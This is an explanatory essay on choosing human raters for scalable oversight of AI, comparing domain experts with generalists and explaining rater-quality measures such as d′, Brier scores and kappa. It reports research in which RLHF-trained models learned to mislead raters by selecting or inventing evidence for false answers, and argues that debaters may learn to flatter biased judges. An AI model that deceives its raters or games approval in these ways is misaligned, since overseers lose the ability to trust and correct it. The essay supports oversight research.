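# Choosing human raters for scalable oversight: domain expertise or general reasoning skill

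## Why does it matter who judges an AI's work?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Those people still have to judge whether the code is good. Methods such as a second AI that criticises the first, or a debate between two AIs, can help them, but each leaves a person to decide something at the end.

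A rater is a person who judges an AI's output. Some raters are domain experts, with training or work experience in the question's field. Others are generalists, who have no special knowledge of the field but may reason and weigh arguments well. It is an open question which group should do the judging, and few experiments have compared the two directly.

Developers use human verdicts both to evaluate how good or safe a model is and to train it. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters score or compare a model's answers. Developers then fit a second model to predict the raters' verdicts, and adjust the first model until its answers score highly. A wrong verdict in an evaluation makes the developers' measurement less accurate. A mistake that raters make regularly during training does more damage, because convincing wrong answers then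 earn as much reward as right ones, and the model drifts towards producing them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. After the model was trained on a reward learned from the public's preferences between chatbots, the freelancers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more often right. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to pick evidence selectively, or invent it, and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

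A second model wrote programs, and its raters had some knowledge of the field. They were ten students of computing or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. This half of the experiment is weaker evidence because the researchers had built the training reward to imitate the students' habit of running only a couple of simple tests, so the reward had that weakness from the start. The models were also small by 2024 standards and tiny by today's. But the mechanism does not depend on size, and a more capable model has more ways to find what a rater overlooks.

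In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, AISI researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI agents do scientific work, training on human approval will also concentrate their remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the choice of raters partly determines which errors remain. A model will tend to keep making chemistry errors if its raters cannot check a chemical formula, and to keep stating false claims confidently if a confident tone persuades them.

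### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a rater picks one. A rater who decides a debate or a consultancy is usually called a judge. For example, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the traveller chooses Bali. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

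In consultancy, a single advocate is assigned a right or wrong answer and argues for it to the judge, with no opponent. For example, an AI might be told to argue that a contract allows early termination to a judge who has not read the contract. Researchers mostly use consultancy as the baseline that debate has to beat. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to give, and the rater decides whether to accept it. This is closer to how people use chatbots, as when a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together and an AI says yes and explains why.

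According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), earlier researchers tested arrangements such as debate by measuring their effect on the judge's accuracy. That requires questions with known answers, where oversight is least needed. Researchers usually get around this problem with sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts can check, and the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, people without medical training use an AI to answer medical questions, and doctors then mark the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to Cotra (2021) and to Bowman and colleagues (2022).

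A sandwiching experiment that uses experts' verdicts as the answer key can show how close generalists come to experts, but not that generalists did better. To test that, researchers need ground truth (the answer treated as correct when they score raters) from another source, such as a laboratory result or an event that has since happened.

### What people mean by an expert

The word "expert" covers at least four things, and a person can have any one of them without the others. The most visible is a credential, such as a degree, a licence or a job title. Another is knowledge of the field. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who holds substantially more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people do, and who has the skill to apply that knowledge to new questions. Someone who only has a reputation as an expert may lack both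 the knowledge and the skill. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, in which Dawes found many credentials but doubtful evidence of the skill they were supposed to certify.

Practice at the rating task is a separate qualification. A cardiologist who has never graded a chatbot's answers doesn't know the ways chatbots go wrong. A crowd worker who has graded thousands of answers may know them well, even without knowing any cardiology. A measured record of accuracy is the only one of the four qualifications that directly shows whether a rater's verdicts are right. It is also the rarest, because somebody has to know the correct answers to compile it.

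Reasoning skill differs from all of these. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler write that expertise comes from experience and training, whereas intelligence is "pure reasoning ability". Psychologists measure several reasoning traits, meaning abilities or dispositions not tied to one field. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known test item, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents, and roughly half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. A rater who doesn't check their first answer to a puzzle may well accept a fluent paragraph without checking it.

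### Debate as an amplifier

The case for choosing judges by how they reason goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving and Askell (2019) wrote when both were at OpenAI. The paper starts with why people fail when simply asked for the right answer. They have biases, they cannot think for long enough, and they lack domain knowledge. Some questions also span more fields than any one person has mastered. Debate might overcome these limits because a judge can follow an argument she could not have produced, and can test it for consistency and against the facts she can check.

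In this account, whether debate overcomes a judge's biases depends on the judge, because debate makes good judgment better and bad judgment worse. If a biased judge is willing to adjust when somebody points out the bias, an honest debater will do so and the verdict will improve. But against a judge who welcomes whatever confirms her opinion, the best strategy is to flatter that opinion, and debaters who train against her will learn to do it.

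Irving and Askell infer from this that there may be a threshold of judge ability above which the winning strategy is to tell the truth and below which it is to deceive. They call the idea "only intuition" and describe two ways it could fail. The region in between might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If something like this threshold does exist, a small difference in ability between two raters could decide whether the whole method works when they are near it, but would hardly matter when they are far from it.

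Irving and Askell hope that some people can judge well enough, because a large forecasting project identified "superforecasters", amateurs who consistently predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. There might likewise be "superjudges", whom researchers could find, train or assemble into teams. Irving and Askell admit that it is not obvious that a good filter for such people exists. Researchers could compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, those of people who had more time, or expert opinion. But a filter can introduce biases of its own, and researchers need an independent source of truth to test whether it works, which they lack in the cases where the filter would be most valuable.

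Knowledge of one field is little help in judging another, but Irving and Askell suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments could carry over. If it does, developers could test judges on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions without known answers. If it doesn't, every field needs its own judges, and no one is qualified to judge questions that go beyond what any human knows. This was a conjecture in 2019. Irving and Askell gave reasons to investigate it, and warned that expertise in a field may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate.

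### The case for knowledge

Every argument depends on facts that the judge has to accept or reject. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. Arguing about how it landed won't help the judge, who has no way to check. Technical questions are often like this for an outsider. In a dispute about whether a drug damages the liver, a generalist may follow each step and still not know whether the enzyme reading the argument depends on is alarming or ordinary.

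A judge without domain knowledge can pick the wrong side because they misunderstand the question. In one informal trial at OpenAI, two debaters with expert knowledge argued about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The lay judge misread the question and sided with the dishonest debater, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge, including those who only read the transcript, identified the honest side. These are two anecdotes, and colleagues at an AI company are not typical laypeople, but they suggest that a judge can learn some of the missing knowledge during a debate if someone notices the gap.

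Goldman's paper describes the general form of the difficulty, which philosophers call the novice/expert problem. The problem is how a novice can be justified in believing one of two apparent experts who disagree, when she has no opinion of her own that she trusts. Goldman sorts what the experts tell her into exoteric statements, which she can check, and esoteric ones, which she cannot. Most premises of a technical argument are esoteric. The novice will also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, since one expert will call the support strong and the other will deny it.

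Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she might use instead:

- the arguments the two experts give, including how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- credentials and other appraisals of the experts by people competent to give them
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past record of being right

A judge in an AI debate is in nearly the same position but has less evidence. The two debaters have the same interest in winning, and they are often copies of one model, so they share a track record and have no separate credentials. Agreement from further copies would add little, because on Goldman's analysis a second opinion counts only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is true than when it is false, and a copy tends to repeat the original's mistakes. Goldman thinks the past record may be a novice's best evidence, but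 the judge can use it only to decide how far to trust the model in general, so she has to rely on the arguments to work out which copy is lying.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) doubts that any amount of AI assistance would enable average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to evaluate new work in string theory. His doubt seems justified, but most of what raters judge is much less difficult, and the example does not show how difficult work must be before assistance is no longer enough.

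### The case for reasoning skill

Goldman argues that a novice can still reason about which expert to believe, even when she can't assess any single claim. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows the subject better and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the novice judges how much the experts know from how they argue. This requires a rater to track carefully which points got a reply, whether the reply addressed the point, and whether a debater has quietly changed position. She also needs to be willing to drop the side she began with, which may be harder for a specialist who arrives with a firm opinion than for an outsider.

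Neil Levy, another philosopher, thinks this solution is mostly an illusion. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points to public disputes over climate science, where practised contrarians produce fluent rebuttals on demand. A layperson can detect familiarity with the issue and skill in argument, but a well-prepared debater will appear more impressive than a real expert who lacks that skill. Levy thinks Goldman's other tests work no better. For instance, to tell a sound consensus from groupthink, a layperson has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which is itself expert knowledge.

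Levy's objection looks strong against consultancy, especially since Wen and colleagues found that training on approval produces exactly the polished advocate Levy describes, and consultancy has no opponent to answer it. In debate, if the advocates are equally skilled, polish favours neither, and any remaining difference between them should have more to do with the truth. Levy also grants, in a footnote, that settling a dispute arguably takes less expertise than answering the question from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. AISI leaves the matter open, noting in its agenda that people can judge how trustworthy an expert is from surface features such as tone and crispness, and asking whether similar signals exist for AI models. Those features are the first signals one would expect to become unreliable in a model trained on human approval.

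The other argument for generalists is that experts are less dependable than their knowledge suggests. Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had mostly studied the successes of professionals such as firefighters and nurses. They set out to find where they disagreed, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have practised in it for a long time with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did not meet them, and they predicted no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

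Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that the same professional has skill at some tasks and little at others that look similar. Auditors, for example, do well with accounts receivable and much less well with signs of fraud. Professionals can't use their confidence to tell which tasks they are skilled at, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one.

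Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition weaken the case for choosing raters by domain knowledge. A virologist has had years of feedback on which experiments work, but probably almost none on which of an AI's explanations of an experiment are false. In the situations that scalable oversight is meant for, feedback is slow or never comes, so no rater meets the second condition. However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. An expert who slows down, looks up the reference and redoes the calculation does not depend on it, and may be right where a generalist could only guess. How much raters gain from knowledge therefore depends partly on how much time they have, and three minutes per answer leaves little time for such checks.

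### More than a shortage of knowledge

Researchers at AISI and elsewhere have put the knowledge problem in a wider frame. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- people's judgments are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and disagree about them
- raters tire and lose focus, and their throughput (how many outputs they can judge) is low
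- counterfactual reasoning, about how things might have gone under other conditions, is hard for them
- they cannot verify work that lies beyond their own expertise

Hiring domain experts directly addresses judges' lack of factual knowledge. It might also help with counterfactual reasoning, since someone who knows how a system works can more easily say what would have happened otherwise. There is no strong reason to expect expertise to remove bias, and it cannot settle whose values should count. Choosing better reasoners might do more to reduce bias, but they will still lack facts. Bowkis and colleagues expect that selecting and training judges carefully would improve human judgement, but would probably still not be enough for the hardest research questions, on which experts themselves disagree.

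There may be too few experts to judge all of an AI's work. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning an advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions. Few specialist fields could supply that many people, so even a developer convinced that experts judge better would have to decide which questions to reserve for them.

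## How can we tell whether one rater is better than another?

To decide which questions to send to experts, a developer needs to know how much better experts judge them than other raters do. Accuracy, the share of a rater's verdicts that match the ground truth, can rank a careless rater above a careful one because it also depends on how often the model is right.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, so someone who accepted all its advice without looking at the cases would have scored 77%.

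A rater who checks the AI's output can score lower than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The table applies those two rates to models of varying accuracy.

| Share of the model's outputs that are correct | Accuracy of a rater who accepts everything | Accuracy of a rater with the experts' two rates |
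|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 77% | 77% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

Once the model is right more than about 81% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is more accurate than the experts, despite never catching an error. Accuracy therefore becomes a worse measure of raters as models improve. A simple fix is to average the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. This average is 67% for the experts and 50% for the rater who accepts everything, however good the model is.

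### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory offers a fuller answer. Researchers developed it for tasks such as watching a radar screen, where an operator can miss a real aircraft or raise the alarm over nothing. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who supervise AI. The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. From these come discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and response bias, written c:

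d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Discrimination (d′) is how far apart right and wrong outputs look to the rater, and a d′ of 0 means she rejects both equally often. Response bias (c) is her overall tendency to accept or reject outputs. With this definition of a hit, a positive c means she is reluctant to reject and a negative c means she rejects readily.

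For the *EduPanel* experts, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.13 and c about 0.72. They could tell good ratings from bad ones moderately well, but they accepted many bad ones. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly rejected about 29% of the correct ratings. Whether that would be better depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A rater should reject readily if a missed error could poison somebody, but not if every rejection means a day of rework. Berger and colleagues also found that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. Low discrimination is a more serious fault than bias, because a developer can ask raters to be stricter but can't instruct them to see a difference they miss.

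The sign of c varies between papers. Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, so for them a negative c means a tendency to accept, while d′ is the same under either definition. Perfect scores cause another problem, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also uses, adds half a hit and one item:

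H* = (hits + 0.5) / (N + 1)

A rater who catches every error has a hit rate of 1, which makes z infinite. Computing the hit rate as (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1), where N is the number of wrong outputs in the test, keeps z finite. The false-alarm rate is adjusted the same way, using the number of correct outputs. A rater who catches 20 errors out of 20 then has a z of 1.98, and one who catches 200 out of 200 has a z of 2.81. Since d′ is the z of the hit rate minus the z of the false-alarm rate, a short test limits how high d′ can be, so raters who took tests of different lengths are hard to compare.

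Counting only the errors a rater catches is as misleading as counting only accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Together the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, whether or not they saw an account of how the recommender had reached its choice. But as that account became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The study didn't test human raters, but a person who rejected nearly everything would score just as well on a count of caught errors.

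Knowledge may improve discrimination without affecting bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in Britain judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, and some of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. People who knew more about the task had better discrimination (d′), but their knowledge made no detectable difference to bias (c). Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to this shift. That goes further than their data, because the participants were members of the public who each did only ten practice trials and ten test trials. Still, the result is a reason to measure discrimination and bias separately when comparing experts with generalists.

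### Confidence

Raters can also say how sure they are of each verdict, and a developer can use that to decide which verdicts to check again. This works only if the rater is well calibrated, meaning that her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, about nine in ten of the verdicts she is 90% sure of should be right.

The most common score for such probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

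Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A rater's Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over the outputs she rates, where p is her probability that an output is correct, and o is 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Zero is a perfect score, and a rater who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a rater says 90% for ten answers. If nine are correct, her score is 0.09. If only six are correct, it is 0.33, which is worse than if she had said 50% for every answer.

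A good rater is well calibrated and can also tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 77 of 100 answers are correct. A rater who says 77% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't distinguished between them, and her Brier score is 0.177. Another rater says 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are correct, and 50% for the other 40, of which 20 are correct. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.129, because she has identified the group that contains most of the errors. Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions or on equally difficult ones. If 90 of the 100 answers had been correct, the first rater could have scored 0.09 by saying 90% for every answer.

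### Agreement between raters

All these measures need ground truth. When researchers have none, they often report how far raters agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason as raw accuracy, since two people who both say "correct" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

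Suppose two raters each say "correct" for 90% of items and agree on 86% of them. By chance, they would both say "correct" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "incorrect" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22, because each rater marks ten items in every hundred "incorrect", but they both mark only three of the same items.

If the same two raters had each said "correct" half the time and still agreed on 86% of items, kappa would have been 0.72. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. The guide describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable in such cases. For the two raters who flag ten items in a hundred, AC1 is 0.83. Both figures are correct,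 but they give very different impressions of the raters, so it is safer to report the full counts, including how many errors both raters flagged.

High agreement on either measure doesn't show that raters are right. James points out that agreement can come from biased or oversimplified guidelines, and that groups of similar experts may agree because they share biases. Low agreement may mean the question is ambiguous. Statisticians can sometimes estimate accuracy from the pattern of disagreements, but only by making assumptions about which errors raters share.

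### How much of a score is luck?

A rater's test score is an estimate of her true accuracy, p. On a test with n items, the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rater who is right 80% of the time, a 20-item test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%.

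Luck in test scores matters most when a developer tests many people and keeps the best. If 50 raters, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a 20-item test, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them gets 19 or 20 right and looks like the "superjudge" that Irving and Askell hoped to find. That person's expected score on a second test is 16. For this reason, Larrick and Feiler stress that superior performance is a sign of expertise only if the person can repeat it.

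To separate two raters reliably takes far more items than that. The number each of them has to judge is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are their true accuracies. The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level. For an 85% rater and a 75% rater, n is about 250. If the gap is 5 points instead of 10, it is about 1,000. When both raters judge the same items, fewer will do, provided that they tend to find the same ones difficult.

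*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences that used human evaluations of long AI-written texts. None used a power calculation to choose its sample size. The median sample was 170 items, which is enough to distinguish two raters of around 80% accuracy only if they differ by about 12 percentage points or more. The median number of raters was three. Adding items does not make up for having so few raters, because three doctors and three laypeople may differ for reasons unrelated to medicine.

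### Unfair comparisons

Even a large experiment can give the wrong answer about experts and generalists if the two groups work under different conditions. Experts usually earn more and often get more time and better tools. According to James, flat payment per item rewards speed over care, and tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. A crowd worker paid a few cents per answer may do badly because she hurried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how much time and what resources human participants had, since people given too little of either look less able than they are. Many papers omit these details, and Mei and colleagues found that only 29% reported what the raters earned.

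The answer key can favour one group too. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* used the decisions of 33 health and social care professionals to establish which scenarios were abuse. It acknowledged that some had limited experience and that others might never have become experts. If 10% of such a key is wrong, a perfect rater scores 90%, while a rater who had the same training as the key's writers and makes the same mistakes can score 100%. An independent key avoids this. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, 10 experienced and 11 less experienced endoscopists each diagnosed 504 growths from video, and the right answers came from a laboratory examination of the tissue.

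People with doctorates have passed through years of selection, so they probably reason better on average than crowd workers, in addition to knowing more about their field. If chemists with doctorates judge an AI's chemistry answers better than crowd workers do, part of the gap may come from reasoning skill rather than knowledge of chemistry. Researchers can separate the two effects only if they measure both knowledge and reasoning in every rater.

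Raters are hard to compare when they have all passed through the same selection. Suppose a reasoning test correlates 0.5 with judging accuracy among adults in general. Among graduate students, whose test scores might be spread only half as widely, the correlation would fall to about 0.28, even though reasoning matters just as much. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It affects tests of knowledge too, so a chemistry exam will predict judging accuracy less well among chemists than among the public.

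Noisy scores shrink correlations further. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and each rater takes a 20-item test, most of the variation in their scores comes from luck, and a true correlation of 0.5 between a trait and accuracy will appear as roughly 0.24. A weak correlation in a small group of highly selected people is therefore poor evidence that a trait is unimportant.

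### Judging raters without an answer key

In the cases that scalable oversight is meant for, there may be no key at all. One approach is to look for two properties that any good judge must have. She should give different verdicts on different cases, and the same verdict when the same case comes round again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which bears the names of the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, combines the two:

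CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases

Discrimination here is the variance between a rater's scores for different cases, which is not the same as d′, a measure that needs ground truth. Inconsistency is the variance between her scores for the same case. (Both are "mean squares", as used in an analysis of variance.) Suppose a rater scores three answers on a scale of up to ten, and scores them again a month later when she has forgotten them. She gives the first answer 9 and then 8, the second 5 and then 6, and the third 2 and then 1. Her index, which is discrimination divided by inconsistency, is about 49. A colleague who gives the same answers 9 and 4, 5 and 8, and 2 and 5 has an index of about 0.8, and his scores contain little except noise.

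Lee and colleagues (2012) list fields in which researchers have measured expertise by these two properties, including livestock judging, auditing, hiring and medical assessment. The method suits work on AI outputs because it requires only that raters judge some items more than once. In trials on mental arithmetic and golf putting, where the right answers are known, the index's ranking of people agreed moderately with their ranking by actual accuracy.

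The match is only moderate because a consistent rater can be consistently wrong. If the rater with an index of 49 had reversed her scale, giving the lowest mark to the answer she thought best and the highest to the one she thought worst, her index would be the same. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions fail. A rater who always prefers the longer AI answer would likewise have a high index. A low index is therefore a good reason to doubt a rater, but a high one is not enough to trust her unless she also does well on at least some gold items, which are questions whose answers the developer already knows.

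## When do experts label and grade better than crowd workers?

Most direct comparisons of experts with other raters come from annotation, which means labeling or scoring texts and images so that researchers can train or test a model. The other raters are usually crowd workers from websites such as Mechanical Turk. They are generalists, but employers rarely select them for how well they reason. A developer can therefore learn from these comparisons what she loses by doing without trained raters, but much less about what a carefully chosen generalist could do.

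In most studies that compare experts with crowd workers, as in many sandwiching experiments, the experts' labels are also the answer key, so crowd workers can't outscore the experts unless someone rechecks the key.

### Everyday language

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In the first, workers scored 100 short headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, as six experts had done. The table shows how closely one rater's scores correlated with the average of five experts' scores (the other five, if the rater was an expert). It also shows how many workers' scores had to be averaged to correlate more closely than a typical expert's.

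| Emotion | One expert | One crowd worker | Workers needed to beat one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | more than 10 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 9 |

A single expert did better than a single worker on every emotion, though only slightly better on anger. Averaging workers' ratings partly cancels out their individual errors, and across the six emotions it took an average of four workers to match an expert. Snow and colleagues paid two dollars for 7,000 headline ratings, so even nine workers per headline cost almost nothing. But the experts agreed only loosely with each other on some emotions, which made them easier to match. Ten workers still fell short only on fear, the emotion on which the experts agreed most.

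The other four tasks gave similar results with ten workers per item. Workers rated how similar two words are (such as boy and lad, or noon and string), and their average correlated 0.95 with older published ratings. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer matched the answer key about 90% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such pairs. They also judged which of two events in a text came first, and matched the key 94% of the time. These tasks require only the text provided and knowledge that any fluent adult has.

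Experts may have little advantage over crowd workers when labelling everyday features of images. *Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance* (2019) describes an experiment by Nowak and Rueger in which experts and Mechanical Turk workers labelled 99 images for features such as the season, the time of day and whether the scene was indoors. The experts agreed with each other more often, but Nowak and Rueger argue that a majority vote among the workers filters out enough noise to match the experts.

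Even if averaging makes ordinary people good enough at ordinary tasks, some of them may be better than others. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited a sample of 459 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each person read ten short passages and highlighted the words in each that answered a question about it. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how much the highlighted words overlapped with the answer key.

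When people were asked to highlight the answers to questions, those with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, after adjustment for age, sex, race and question difficulty. A college degree added only 0.03, which could have been due to chance. Age made a bigger difference. People aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25, and every age group from 40 to 59 scored at least 0.07 higher. Pei and Jurgens suggest that people with graduate degrees may do better partly because their jobs involve more reading. Some of the difference could also come from how precisely people highlighted, because most found the right answer but lost marks for including more words than the answer key did.

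Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for similar differences but found none. They took texts from 14 published political science papers, with one yes-or-no question per paper, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. Each of 165 American crowd workers answered one of these questions about 20 texts, half of which the researchers had picked because language models disagreed about them. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, had answered the same questions using the same written rules.

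Nakamura and colleagues found no clear evidence that workers' background affected how often they agreed with the students. Workers with a bachelor's degree agreed with the students 5 percentage points more often than workers without one. The gap was 6 points for workers who followed the news at least a few times a week, and also 6 points for those who could say what a party manifesto is, though the manifesto gap could have been chance. However, some workers had drawn easier tasks than others. When workers were compared only with others on the same task, all three gaps shrank to between 2 and 3 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Workers who took longer over the survey did no better.

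This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. The researchers measured political knowledge with a single question, which 149 of the 165 workers answered correctly, so the "less knowledgeable" group had only 16 people. The estimate for education was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of several points. The students were also an imperfect standard for comparison, since they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict on one task, spotting emotive rhetoric.

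Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the quality of a label depends more on the text and the coding rule than on the coder, but their own results limit that conclusion. Language models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did, averaging 0.33 against 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters. The texts and rules were identical, so the coder must have made some difference, even if education and a question about manifestos didn't capture it. One possible explanation is how carefully people read.

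### Work that takes a trained eye

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) describes an experiment in which careful reading mattered a great deal. Raters scored stories of up to 150 words from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. Reddit users had written some of the stories, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is very weak by today's standards, had written others from the same prompts. English teachers gave the human stories higher scores than GPT-2's. Crowd workers who saw one story at a time gave the two kinds similar scores, even though the researchers had accepted only workers from English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

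Many of the workers had barely read the stories. Mechanical Turk's records overstated how long they took, because workers open several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between each worker's submissions instead. One worker who had spent six minutes per story according to the records had a true median of 13 seconds. The fastest English teacher took about four times as long as that. Dropping everyone whose median was under 40 seconds removed 42% of the ratings on average. Results also varied by day. Three batches of workers with identical qualifications rated the same human-written stories on different days, and the second day's workers agreed with each other no better than chance on three of the four qualities.

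So part of what looks like expertise here is care, and the teachers had more reason to be careful. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* paid its crowd workers 20 cents a story. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a later experiment with the same design, in which certified English teachers earned about 70 cents a story and spent up to a minute and a half on each. They didn't know who had written the stories, and they too preferred the human-written ones on everything except grammar, where the difference was unclear.

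But care does not explain everything, because Karpinska and colleagues found another way to improve the crowd's ratings. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side, they gave the human story clearly higher scores. They could evidently see the difference, but they lacked a standard for judging a single story, which a teacher who has marked hundreds of essays already has. A developer can supply a good part of that expertise by giving raters something to compare.

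Even the teachers found the machine-written stories hard to judge. They spent longer on them than on the human-written ones and agreed with each other less.

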